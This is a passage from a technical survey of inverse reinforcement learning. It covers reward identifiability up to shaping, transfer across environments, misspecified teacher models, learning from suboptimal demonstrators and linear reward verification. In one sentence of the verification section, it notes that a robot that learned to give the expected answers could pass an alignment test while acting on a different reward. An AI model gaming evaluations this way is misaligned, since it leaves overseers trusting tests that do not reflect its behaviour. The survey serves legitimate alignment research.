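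The frequencies of the teacher's actions therefore reveal differences in Q. But Q combines the immediate reward with the value of whatever comes next, and the frequencies don't separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The terms in v are potential shaping with potential −v, so the demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping. On a grid with 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 100 values of v remain unknown.

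### Adding a second environment

A second teacher with the same reward in a different environment gives another formula of this kind, with its own policy π₂ and value function v₂. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action:

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s).

There are 2|S| unknowns, and a constant can always be added to the reward. The two teachers therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix on the left has rank 2|S| − 1. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) introduced the rank condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and extended it to more than two teachers.

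The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. On a 100-state grid, the condition also held when only the agent's chance of slipping changed, or when only the teacher's discount factor did.

The reward can't be fully recovered, however many teachers there are, when part of the state changes by itself, as the weather does. A bonus that depends only on the weather adds the same amount to every policy's total, so no behaviour can reveal it. That ambiguity does no harm if the agent can't affect the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular environment, which is that watching a teacher there would add no information about the reward. On a grid with random wind, demonstrations from four teachers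 who faced different wind patterns were enough to plan for any other pattern, although they didn't fully determine the reward.

Linear rewards help too, because few shaping terms are weighted sums of the features. Rolland and colleagues show this with a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. But the true reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, and when the learner was given these features, two environments determined the weights exactly.

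### A recovered reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the learner knows the teachers' policies exactly. Cao and colleagues had already warned that errors in the estimated policies could matter a great deal if the equations were nearly redundant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the rank condition holds but the learner recovers the negative of the true reward.

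A machine is either off or on, and the true reward is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. At each step the agent can wait or press a button. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ = 1. The learner observes one teacher in each of two environments.

- **Mostly off:** the machine is off at the next step with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- **Mostly on:** the machine is off at the next step with probability 0.25, but waiting while it is off raises this by a small amount β.

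In the mostly-off environment the teacher's actions have no effect, so the teacher chooses evenly between them, which is optimal for both the true reward and its negative. In the mostly-on environment the teacher has a slight reason to press the button when the machine is off. For β = 0.01, the formula for π gives a probability of pressing of 50.2 per cent under the true reward and 49.8 per cent under its negative. The learner would need about 200,000 observations of that choice to get an estimated frequency two standard errors away from one half. Although the rank condition holds for every β above zero, with fewer observations the learner may well return the negative reward, under which both teachers look almost optimal.

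Now put the learner in an environment where its choice matters. The machine starts on or off with equal probability. While it is off, waiting keeps it off and pressing the button turns it on for good. An agent with the true reward presses with probability 0.79 at each step, and an agent with the negative reward presses with probability 0.04. The learner's total, including the bonus for randomness, is about 11.4 instead of 16.2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report this loss as 4.81. (The formula they print for this environment describes a different one, where the loss would be only 1.14, but their figure matches the environment described here.)

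### Angles between environments

They address this by measuring how different two environments are. For each environment, the possible shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)] form an |S|-dimensional subspace of the space of all rewards. A teacher's behaviour determines the reward up to a term in this subspace, and two teachers' behaviour determines it up to a term that lies in both of their subspaces.

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later one is defined the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. For two environments the first principal angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The important angle is the second, θ₂, and the rank condition is only that it is not zero. In the example with the machine,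 θ₂ is about 0.37 degrees at β = 0.01 and 36 degrees at β = 0.75, the largest value β can take.

Suppose two teachers are each within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward r̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in any other environment in three steps.

1. If a teacher is nearly optimal under r̂, then r̂ differs from the true reward by something close to a shaping term. Its distance from the shaping subspace is at most √(2ε̂/ν), where ν measures how strongly a change in the reward affects behaviour.
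2. The difference between the rewards is therefore close to both subspaces. Leaving aside a constant, its length is at most √(2ε̂/ν)/sin(θ₂/2), which is large if the subspaces are nearly parallel.
3. A difference of length x costs at most x²/(2κ) in any environment, where κ depends on the strength of the entropy bonus.

Together these steps show that r̂ is ε-transferable to every environment with the same states and actions, for

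ε = ε̂ / (κν sin²(θ₂/2)).

Dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) doubles the error if the subspaces are at right angles apart from the constants, and multiplies it by about 98,000 for the machine at β = 0.01.

The other constants also weaken the guarantee severely. For a teacher with the usual entropy bonus, 1/ν contains the factors |A|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)) and exp(2r_max/(λ(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest possible reward. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and r_max = λ = 1, the product of these two factors is about 2 trillion. Halving λ makes the teacher more consistent but squares the exponential factor, which weakens the guarantee further. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for a teacher with no randomness, unless the set of possible rewards is restricted. Replacing the usual entropy bonus with one based on the Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential dependence on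 the horizon. All of these are worst-case bounds, more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for predicting a loss.

With only one teacher, the learner can still transfer the reward to similar environments. Let θ_max be the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and let B be the largest distance between two candidate rewards. The loss is then at most

(2/κ) · max{ 2ε̂/ν, B² sin² θ_max }.

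Two teachers should therefore come from environments that differ a lot, whereas a reward learned from one teacher is safest where little has changed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that

sin θ_max ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · √(|S|/|A|) · ‖P − P′‖,

where ‖P − P′‖ measures the change in the transition probabilities. On a grid with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 45, so this inequality guarantees a small angle only if the change is well below 0.02.

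An experiment tested the two-teacher result on a windy grid, where one teacher faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the teachers' environments more different and increased θ₂. The recovered reward then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions.

### Learning over a series of tasks

A learner that will face many environments could ask for help only when it needs it. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose reward in each task is the sum of a known part, such as a bonus for parking, and an unknown part that never changes, such as consideration for other drivers. The person teaches by acting optimally, with no randomness.

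If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the unknown part of the reward by binary search. In each state, the teacher can either stay or move to a reference state with reward 0. The teacher stays if the known and unknown rewards add up to more than zero. By adjusting the known reward, the learner halves the range of possible values for every state at once. Starting from a range of −1 to 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. The known reward also fixes the scale of the unknown reward, which the learner could not otherwise infer from an optimal teacher's behaviour.

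Usually the learner has to take the tasks as they come. In this version it proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than ε. For linear rewards with k features, Amin and colleagues keep an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible, and the learner acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake shows that the teacher's policy beats the learner's under the true weights, although it didn't under the central ones. This rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a new, smaller one around the other half. The true weights and a small region around them always survive, so the shrinking has to stop. The number of mistakes is at most

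2k(k + 1) · log(4√k/ε),

when the weights lie between −1 and 1 and ε is measured after multiplying totals by (1 − γ)/k. For ten features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 in the total reward, that is about 1,570 mistakes over any number of tasks, in any environments. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of k log(1/ε).

This bound doesn't imply that the learner ever finds the true weights. If the environment never changes, some directions may stay unknown permanently, but the learner can copy the teacher and make no more mistakes. If a new environment makes one of those directions important, the learner may make a mistake there and get a demonstration that helps. This method requires somebody to check every policy, and the learner has to be somewhere its mistakes are acceptable.

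### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Changing the environment may be easier than collecting more demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change the weight or friction of an object itself, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the teacher's next demonstration from a fixed list. The reward is linear in known features, and the teacher is entropy-regularised with a known λ.

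Their method is based on an information matrix for each environment, which measures how much the teacher's behaviour there would change if the weights changed. Formally, it is the matrix of second derivatives of the teacher's best achievable total with respect to the weights. For a single choice between options with features x and y, with λ = 1, it is

p(1 − p)(x − y)(x − y)ᵀ,

where p is the probability that the teacher picks x. Suppose one road offers only the right lane or the hard shoulder, and another only the middle lane or the hard shoulder. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the right-lane road has information 0.229 about the right-lane weight and none about the other. The middle-lane road has information 0.214 about the middle-lane weight only.

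Information from successive demonstrations adds up. To choose the next environment, the learner scores each candidate by the information it would add relative to the information already collected, in the direction where that ratio is largest. After nine demonstrations on the right-lane road and one on the middle-lane road, the scores are 1/9 and 1, so the learner asks for another on the middle-lane road. The score, multiplied by a term for sampling noise, also bounds the loss from using the current reward in that environment, so the learner asks for a demonstration where the guarantee for its current reward is worst.

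The true matrices depend on the weights, which the learner doesn't know. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments until the estimated weights are reliable, and only then let the learner choose. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and each round has a limited number of trajectories, then after N trajectories the loss in every listed environment is, up to logarithms, at most of order

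d · d⋆ / N.

Here d is the number of directions of the weights that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a version of d adjusted for noise. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. Simply rotating through the list has a corresponding guarantee with the number of environments in place of d, which is worse if many environments are redundant.

Halving the loss therefore takes twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under Abbeel and Ng's bound. The improvement comes from the teacher's randomness. A learner that chooses at random in the same way changes its behaviour gradually as its weights change, so near the true weights its loss grows with the square of the error. On the right-lane road, an error of 0.1 in the weight causes a loss of about 0.0011, and an error of 0.05 causes a quarter of that.

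For environments that aren't on the list, Villin and colleagues add a term that no amount of data removes. It is proportional to how much information the new environment gives about directions that no listed environment reveals. If the list contained only the right-lane road, a learner that left the middle-lane weight at zero would choose evenly on the middle-lane road and lose 0.078 there. Only a better list would reduce this loss, however many demonstrations the learner had seen. With both roads on the list, the learner could also handle a road that offers only those two lanes, although the teacher never demonstrated that choice.

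Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" lists of environments, rewards transferred about equally poorly between every pair. In the "mixed" lists, some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
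|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rotation through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments well matters most when those on the list reveal different information. In that case, rotation barely outperformed cloning. When all the environments revealed the same information, the methods performed about equally.

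Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a test with 100 random mazes, where it needed 20 to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. This result is for the version without a warm-up, which the theorem doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A teacher who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that all the reachable squares are equally good, which is useful to know in other mazes.

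### Hidden directions

Teaching risk has much the same geometry, since it measures the part of w* that the learner's worldview leaves out. A learner that has every feature but has seen the teacher in too few environments can't estimate the weights in directions that never affected the teacher's behaviour. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help in either case.

Directions that are almost hidden weaken the bounds in both settings. A sensor that barely detects such a direction brings the teaching risk down to zero, but the bound is then divided by σ(A), which is small. Similarly, two nearly equivalent environments satisfy the rank condition, but the bound is then divided by sin²(θ₂/2), which is also small.

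Shaping terms, though, are harmless in the environment where the learner couldn't detect them and cause losses only when the environment changes, while a missing feature can cause a loss even in the teacher's own environment. The two problems also need different remedies. Watching the driver on a hundred different roads wouldn't teach the car that detects only the right lane to prefer the middle lane to the hard shoulder, because its sensors give the same reading in both places on every road.

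## Teachers who do not act optimally

Feature matching limits only the learner's loss relative to the teacher. With π_T and π_L again standing for the teacher's and the learner's policies, the learner's gap to the best policy π* is

R(π*) − R(π_L) = [R(π*) − R(π_T)] + [R(π_T) − R(π_L)] ≤ g_T + ε,

where g_T is the teacher's gap to the optimum and ε is the matching error. If the learner lacks features or the reward isn't linear, the larger bounds from earlier sections replace ε. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not g_T, so copying a poor teacher is safe only relative to that teacher.

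A learner that infers a reward and optimises it can do much better or much worse than the teacher. Suppose a driver chooses once per trip between the middle lane, the right lane and the hard shoulder, which give rewards of 7.8, 6.0 and 0.6. A careless driver chooses them on 70, 25 and 5 per cent of trips and averages 7.0. A learner that matches this driver's features also averages 7.0, but one that assumes the most frequent choice is the best always uses the middle lane and gets 7.8.

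Suppose another driver pulls over on half of all trips, wrongly believing the engine is overheating, and uses the middle lane on 30 per cent and the right lane on 20 per cent. This driver averages a reward of 3.8, and so does a learner that matches the driver's features. The learner that trusts frequencies pulls over on every trip and earns 0.6.

### Three models of the teacher

To infer a reward, the learner needs a model of how the teacher's choices depend on it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models.

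- **Optimal:** the teacher always takes a best action.
- **Boltzmann-rational:** the teacher takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards.
- **Maximum causal entropy:** the teacher is entropy-regularised, as in the transfer results, with α in place of λ.

Under the optimal model, the teacher never makes mistakes. So if a driver takes each of the three options at least once in a hundred trips, all three must be equally good, and the only linear reward that makes them so is zero.

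Under the Boltzmann model, teachers make mistakes, but the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. If the driver uses the middle lane on 98 trips and each of the other two options once, a learner with β = 1 infers that the middle lane is worth ln 98, or about 4.6, more than either. An occasional mistake therefore does little harm, but the learner interprets a habitual one as a preference.

The maximum-entropy model predicts different probabilities from the Boltzmann-rational model when one choice leads to others. Suppose one road leads to a single route worth 1, and another leads to a junction with ten routes worth 0.5 each. With β = α = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the second road with probability 0.38, while a maximum-entropy driver takes it with probability 0.86, because choosing at random among the ten routes adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the road's value.

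A wrong model of the teacher can harm reward inference more than the teacher's irrationality does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated teachers with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. When the learner knew the teacher's bias, which bias it was affected the quality of the inferred reward far less than wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did. In one example, a teacher who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer of two rewards and goes to it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

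### Separating values from planning errors

The learner could try to infer the teacher's way of planning together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. Even if the learner knows the person's policy π in every state, every reward R satisfies p(R) = π for some planner p, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

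The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. They show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always outputs π;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
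- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In any correct pair, applying the planner to the reward produces π, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A program for each absurd pair is only a few lines longer than the program for π.

A similar construction reverses the person's values. For any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, let −p be the planner that changes the sign of its reward before applying p. Then (−p, −R) explains the same behaviour, because the two sign changes cancel. Its program is only slightly longer. For example, a driver with weights (0.6, 0.8) who plans perfectly behaves exactly like one with weights (−0.6, −0.8) who always chooses the worst option. A learner that accepted the second explanation and optimised the reward with negative weights would park on the hard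 shoulder, losing 7.2.

These results hold for any programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd ones. For instance, a realistic planner has to specify why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, but the sign reversal doesn't depend on it.

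The argument still allows inference with extra assumptions. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about values and rationality that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, since it specifies the planner. Syed and Schapire make another by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out both the zero reward and the sign-reversed driver.

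Learning the planner from data still requires some assumptions. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident manner that his hand is better. The same action fits these two opposite goals. Seeing whether her decision procedure used the cards or Bob's manner would reveal which goal she had, if the observer knew what the procedure's internal variables stood for. That is much harder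 to establish in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023) work out how wrong the learner's assumed model of the teacher can be when the learner has unlimited data. The table shows which departures from each model are harmless, first if the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and then if it must rank all policies in the same order.

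| Learner's model | Harmless for the optimal policies | Harmless for the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the teacher sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong α |

The Boltzmann model can therefore be wrong about how often each mistake occurs and still work in the teacher's own environment, as long as no mistake is as common as the best action. The careless driver meets this condition, but the driver who worries about the engine doesn't.

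None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. That result concerns exact agreement and does not establish how large the error in the reward can be. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. In that paper, the distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one, however small the error in the discount factor.

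Shaping terms cancel only at the right discount factor. Suppose a driver can go straight to a destination or take a detour, and a change to the reward adds 900 on entering the detour and subtracts 1,000 one step later. If the driver's discount factor is γ = 0.9, the change is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the driver behaves the same with or without it. At γ = 0.89, the change makes the detour worth 10 more. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.89 observes the same behaviour under both rewards, even though the detour's value differs between them at that discount factor, so its inference must be wrong for at least one of them.

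A learner's errors about the environment have a similar effect. On a slippery grid, a teacher who steers right may move right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Steering right earns an average of 1 if all three moves have a reward of 1, and also if the straight move has a reward of −1 and each diagonal move has a reward of 2. A learner that assumes steering is exact would expect steering right to earn 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

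Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. This is because a reward close to zero and its negative both produce nearly random behaviour. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping terms. Such a reversal occurred with the machine in the transfer example.

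All these results are worst cases over a very large set of rewards, including ones with bonuses of 900 that later penalties cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set might remove such cases. Allowing only rewards that depend on a short list of features would exclude most of them, provided those features can still express the true reward.

### When a better model gives a better reward

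Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they too begin with a bad case. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of recorded actions, a teacher who is arbitrarily close to the learner's model of the teacher but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. A real person is unlikely to act like this teacher, who departs from the model only in tiny intervals around exactly the recorded actions.

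Their main result bounds the error under a condition that excludes this construction. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the ones that make the demonstrations most likely under the learner's model. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another, between the teacher's choices and the model's predictions for θ*. Then

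E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ 2D/c.

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c > 0 as the parameters change in any direction. For unlimited data, there is a short proof:

1. No model predicts the teacher better than the teacher's own probabilities do. Choosing θ̂ instead of θ* can therefore improve the average log-probability by at most D.
2. The average log-probability peaks at θ̂, so by the curvature condition it is lower at θ* by at least c‖θ̂ − θ*‖²/2.
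3. Hence c‖θ̂ − θ*‖²/2 ≤ D.

(The published proof is longer and treats one term as a divergence when it need not be one. The argument above avoids that step and needs the curvature condition only for the learner's model.)

Two small examples show how this result fits with Skalse and Abate's. In the first, a driver makes a single choice between the right lane and the hard shoulder, and the true weight on the right lane is 0.6. With β = 1, the model predicts that the driver picks the right lane 64.6 per cent of the time, but out of habit the driver picks it 70 per cent of the time. The learner therefore infers a weight of 0.85, an error of 0.25. If weights lie between −1 and 1, the bound on the error is 0.26.

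In the second example, the options differ by only 0.01 in the same feature, so the model predicts 50.15 per cent. A slight bias lowers the actual figure to 49.8 per cent. The learner infers a weight of −0.8, which has the wrong sign and is off by 1.4. Although D is tiny, the bound is also 1.4, because c is nearly 8,000 times smaller than in the first example.

Hong and colleagues' condition therefore requires every change in the reward to affect behaviour noticeably, whereas Skalse and Abate's bad cases use changes with almost no effect. No positive c exists for the set of all rewards, because shaping terms don't affect behaviour at all. If the reward is linear in a few features and the choices are varied enough, c can be large enough to be useful. The earlier bound on the loss from wrong weights then limits the learner's expected performance gap to diam μ(Π) · √(2D/c).

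The curvature condition can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where moving up is best when the parameter is low or high, but not in between. They also bound D for particular biases, but the bounds are loose. For a teacher with a discount factor of 0.89 and a learner that assumes 0.9, with five actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound on D is 9.1, although D would stay below 1.7 if the learner predicted all five actions with equal probability.

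In experiments by Hong and colleagues, smaller errors in the learner's model of the teacher went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Simulated teachers in three gridworlds underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to future rewards, and others in a Moon-landing game misjudged their engines or were still learning. Ten people played the same game and often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The inferred reward improved as the researchers moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards a policy cloned from these people.

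In every experiment, the learner inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A single number can't represent shaping terms, so the results don't show what would happen with a flexible reward function.

### Unobserved actions and long-term plans

A learner can also be wrong about what the teacher could do or knew. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that if a learner thinks a person can take an action that is unavailable, it may infer that the person values avoiding that action. For example, if a driver stays in the right lane because roadworks have closed the middle one, a learner that doesn't know about the closure may infer that the driver prefers the right lane. It will then keep right on an open road and lose 1.8. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study errors about the available options in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*,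 and Skalse and Abate note that these errors can be catastrophic.

Learning a reward function from video recordings is harder because they don't label actions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Using software that classifies the blow as an ordinary action means assuming that the blow reveals something about the pilot's values.

A teacher's false beliefs cause similar errors. If someone who wants a drink walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew may infer that they like walking.

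Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a learner that observes Alice putting off a tedious task for as long as she can. She has nine days, and an optimal planner would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes optimal planning with random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it on the last day, the learner infers that her behaviour is very noisy and returns to roughly its original estimate. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate costs extra weight, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

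When people follow long-term plans, the model that best predicts their behaviour can have the wrong values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about the plan could easily do worse. A detailed record of how the person works might distinguish the two models, but much of the available data consists of short snapshots of many people. Even long records can omit the goal. For example, a website may record a student reading course notes every day, but not the exam or the job that follows.

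### Learning to do better than the teacher

Syed and Schapire's learner can beat a poor teacher if someone supplies the signs of the weights. Information about how good the demonstrations are can also help. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If a candidate reward gives two demonstrations totals of G₁ and G₂, the model says that the second ranks higher with probability

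exp(G₂) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

T-REX adjusts the reward to make the given rankings likely. D-REX, published the following year, creates the rankings itself by adding increasing amounts of noise to a policy cloned from the demonstrations and assuming that more noise means worse behaviour.

Suppose one driver moves to the middle lane on a quarter of trips and parks on the rest, earning 2.4 on average. A second driver moves over on half of trips and earns 4.2 on average. A learner told that the second driver is better can infer that time in the middle lane is good. If it extrapolates, it will always move over and earn 7.8, far more than either driver. But the ranking gives no information about the right lane, which could be even better.

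Rankings don't help when two teachers are equally good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a declared limit on how far each teacher can be from optimal. It keeps every reward under which all the teachers are within their limits, which extends the feasible reward set to imperfect teachers.

Even one bad driver can reveal a lot this way. The driver who moves over on half of trips has a gap of 3.6. Suppose the learner knows that the gap is at most 3.6, that neither weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1.4. A middle-lane weight above 0.8 would push the gap past 3.6 because the driver parks so often. A weight below 0.67 would also do so, because the right-lane weight would then be too high for a driver who never stays in that lane. Under every remaining reward, the middle lane is within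 0.6 of the best option, and under the reward in the centre of the range it is the best.

Adding teachers can only shrink the set of rewards, and the true reward stays in it if the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the optimal policy can fall short under any reward that remains. They scale rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, and scale each policy's discounted state-action frequencies to add up to 1. If some mixture of the teachers has frequencies d and average limit ε, and the optimal policy has frequencies d*, the shortfall is at most

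‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The mixture is within ε of the best total under any remaining reward, and moving from d to d* can't lower the total by more than ‖d − d*‖₁.

The other bound doesn't need any mixture of teachers to be near-optimal. It limits the shortfall to δ if each reward that makes the optimal policy fall short by more than δ would put some teacher over the limit. Kim and colleagues give a condition that ensures this:

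1. Start from a reward r′ under which the optimal policy really is optimal and some teacher is within δ of the limit.
2. Moving from r′ to the bad reward must raise the optimal policy's total relative to that teacher's.
3. The teacher's gap then exceeds the limit, since the optimal policy itself is now more than δ short and the teacher is even further behind.

The limits therefore have to be nearly exact for some plausible rewards. A generous limit is safe but rules out little.

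Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy learning on a 20 × 20 grid containing 20 portals. In one test, each new teacher knew about one more portal than the last. In the other, each teacher knew about only one portal, and no two teachers knew about the same one. The table shows the average shortfall of the optimal policy under the recovered reward, over 20 random maps.

| Teachers | Method | 1 teacher | 20 teachers |
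|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also trained a small language model to judge arithmetic answers that required up to five software tools. Each teacher used one tool correctly and made incorrect calls to the others. With all five teachers, the feasible-set method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Maximum-entropy learning averaged 32 per cent across different numbers of teachers, worse than chance, because it treated the teachers' frequent errors as preferences. Kim and colleagues left a ranking-based method out of the grid results because it did worse than both and needed an ordering of the teachers.

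The grid experiment measures how good the optimal policy is under the recovered reward rather than how well a learner performs under the true one. A constant reward would therefore get a perfect score of zero. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the teachers over a baseline policy known to be worse. Even then, a low score doesn't guarantee a small performance gap.

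The method also requires knowing how bad the teachers are. If the limit for the driver in the example were 4.5 instead of 3.6, the middle lane could fall short by 1.8 instead of 0.6, and with a limit of 3 no reward would fit. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the learner's performance on validation tests.

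## Linear reward models and human values

One reason to study reward learning is that machines might use it to learn what people value. If human values were a weighted sum of known features, the guarantees for linear rewards would apply to them. Even if they are not, a linear model has practical advantages.

### Readable weights and short tests

A linear reward model requires only a list of the features that matter to people, which is usually easier to give than their weights. After training, anyone can check the learned weights for mistakes. For example, an engineer who finds a positive weight on collisions in a driving model knows that something is wrong before the car moves.

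Linear rewards also make it possible to check an agent with a few questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) describe such a test for a robot that has already learned a reward. They call the robot ε-value aligned if, from every state, its policy earns within ε of the best possible total under the human's reward. They assume that the human and the robot share features and that the robot acts optimally for its own weights w′.

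To test for exact alignment, let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted features from taking action a in state s and then following the human's best policy. The robot passes if

⟨w′, Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)⟩ > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best under the human's reward and every action b that isn't. These are almost the inequalities that define the feasible reward set, but they are strict, so a robot with zero reward fails. As in SCOT, linear programming removes the redundant ones.

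For the driver who should move to the middle lane, the two remaining questions are whether the robot prefers the middle lane to the right lane and whether it prefers the middle lane to the hard shoulder. Two comparisons between routes were also enough in a gridworld where a robot had to reach a green cell on an island without entering the water. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one six-question test classified every robot correctly. In a pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was right 72 per cent of the time.

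Passing a test guarantees good behaviour only in the environment the test covers. A robot with weights (−1, 0.1) passes the driver's test, but parks on the shoulder if roadworks close the middle lane. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially designed environments are enough to verify near-alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, even if the reward isn't linear. But the tester has to know that reward, build both environments and read off the robot's whole policy in each. The tests are also reliable only if the robot's answers reflect the reward it acts on, because a robot that has learned to give the expected answers would pass.

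Choosing the features is the harder part. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) lists three difficulties in doing this by hand: the features have to represent what a user cares about, be expressive enough to distinguish one user from another, and take the right functional form. People also may not have preferences about features. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which proposes asking people about one feature at a time, gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't care about bounciness, colour or size.

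### Optimising an incomplete list

A missing feature caused a limited loss in the driving examples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe conditions under which the loss has no limit. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The human's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world.
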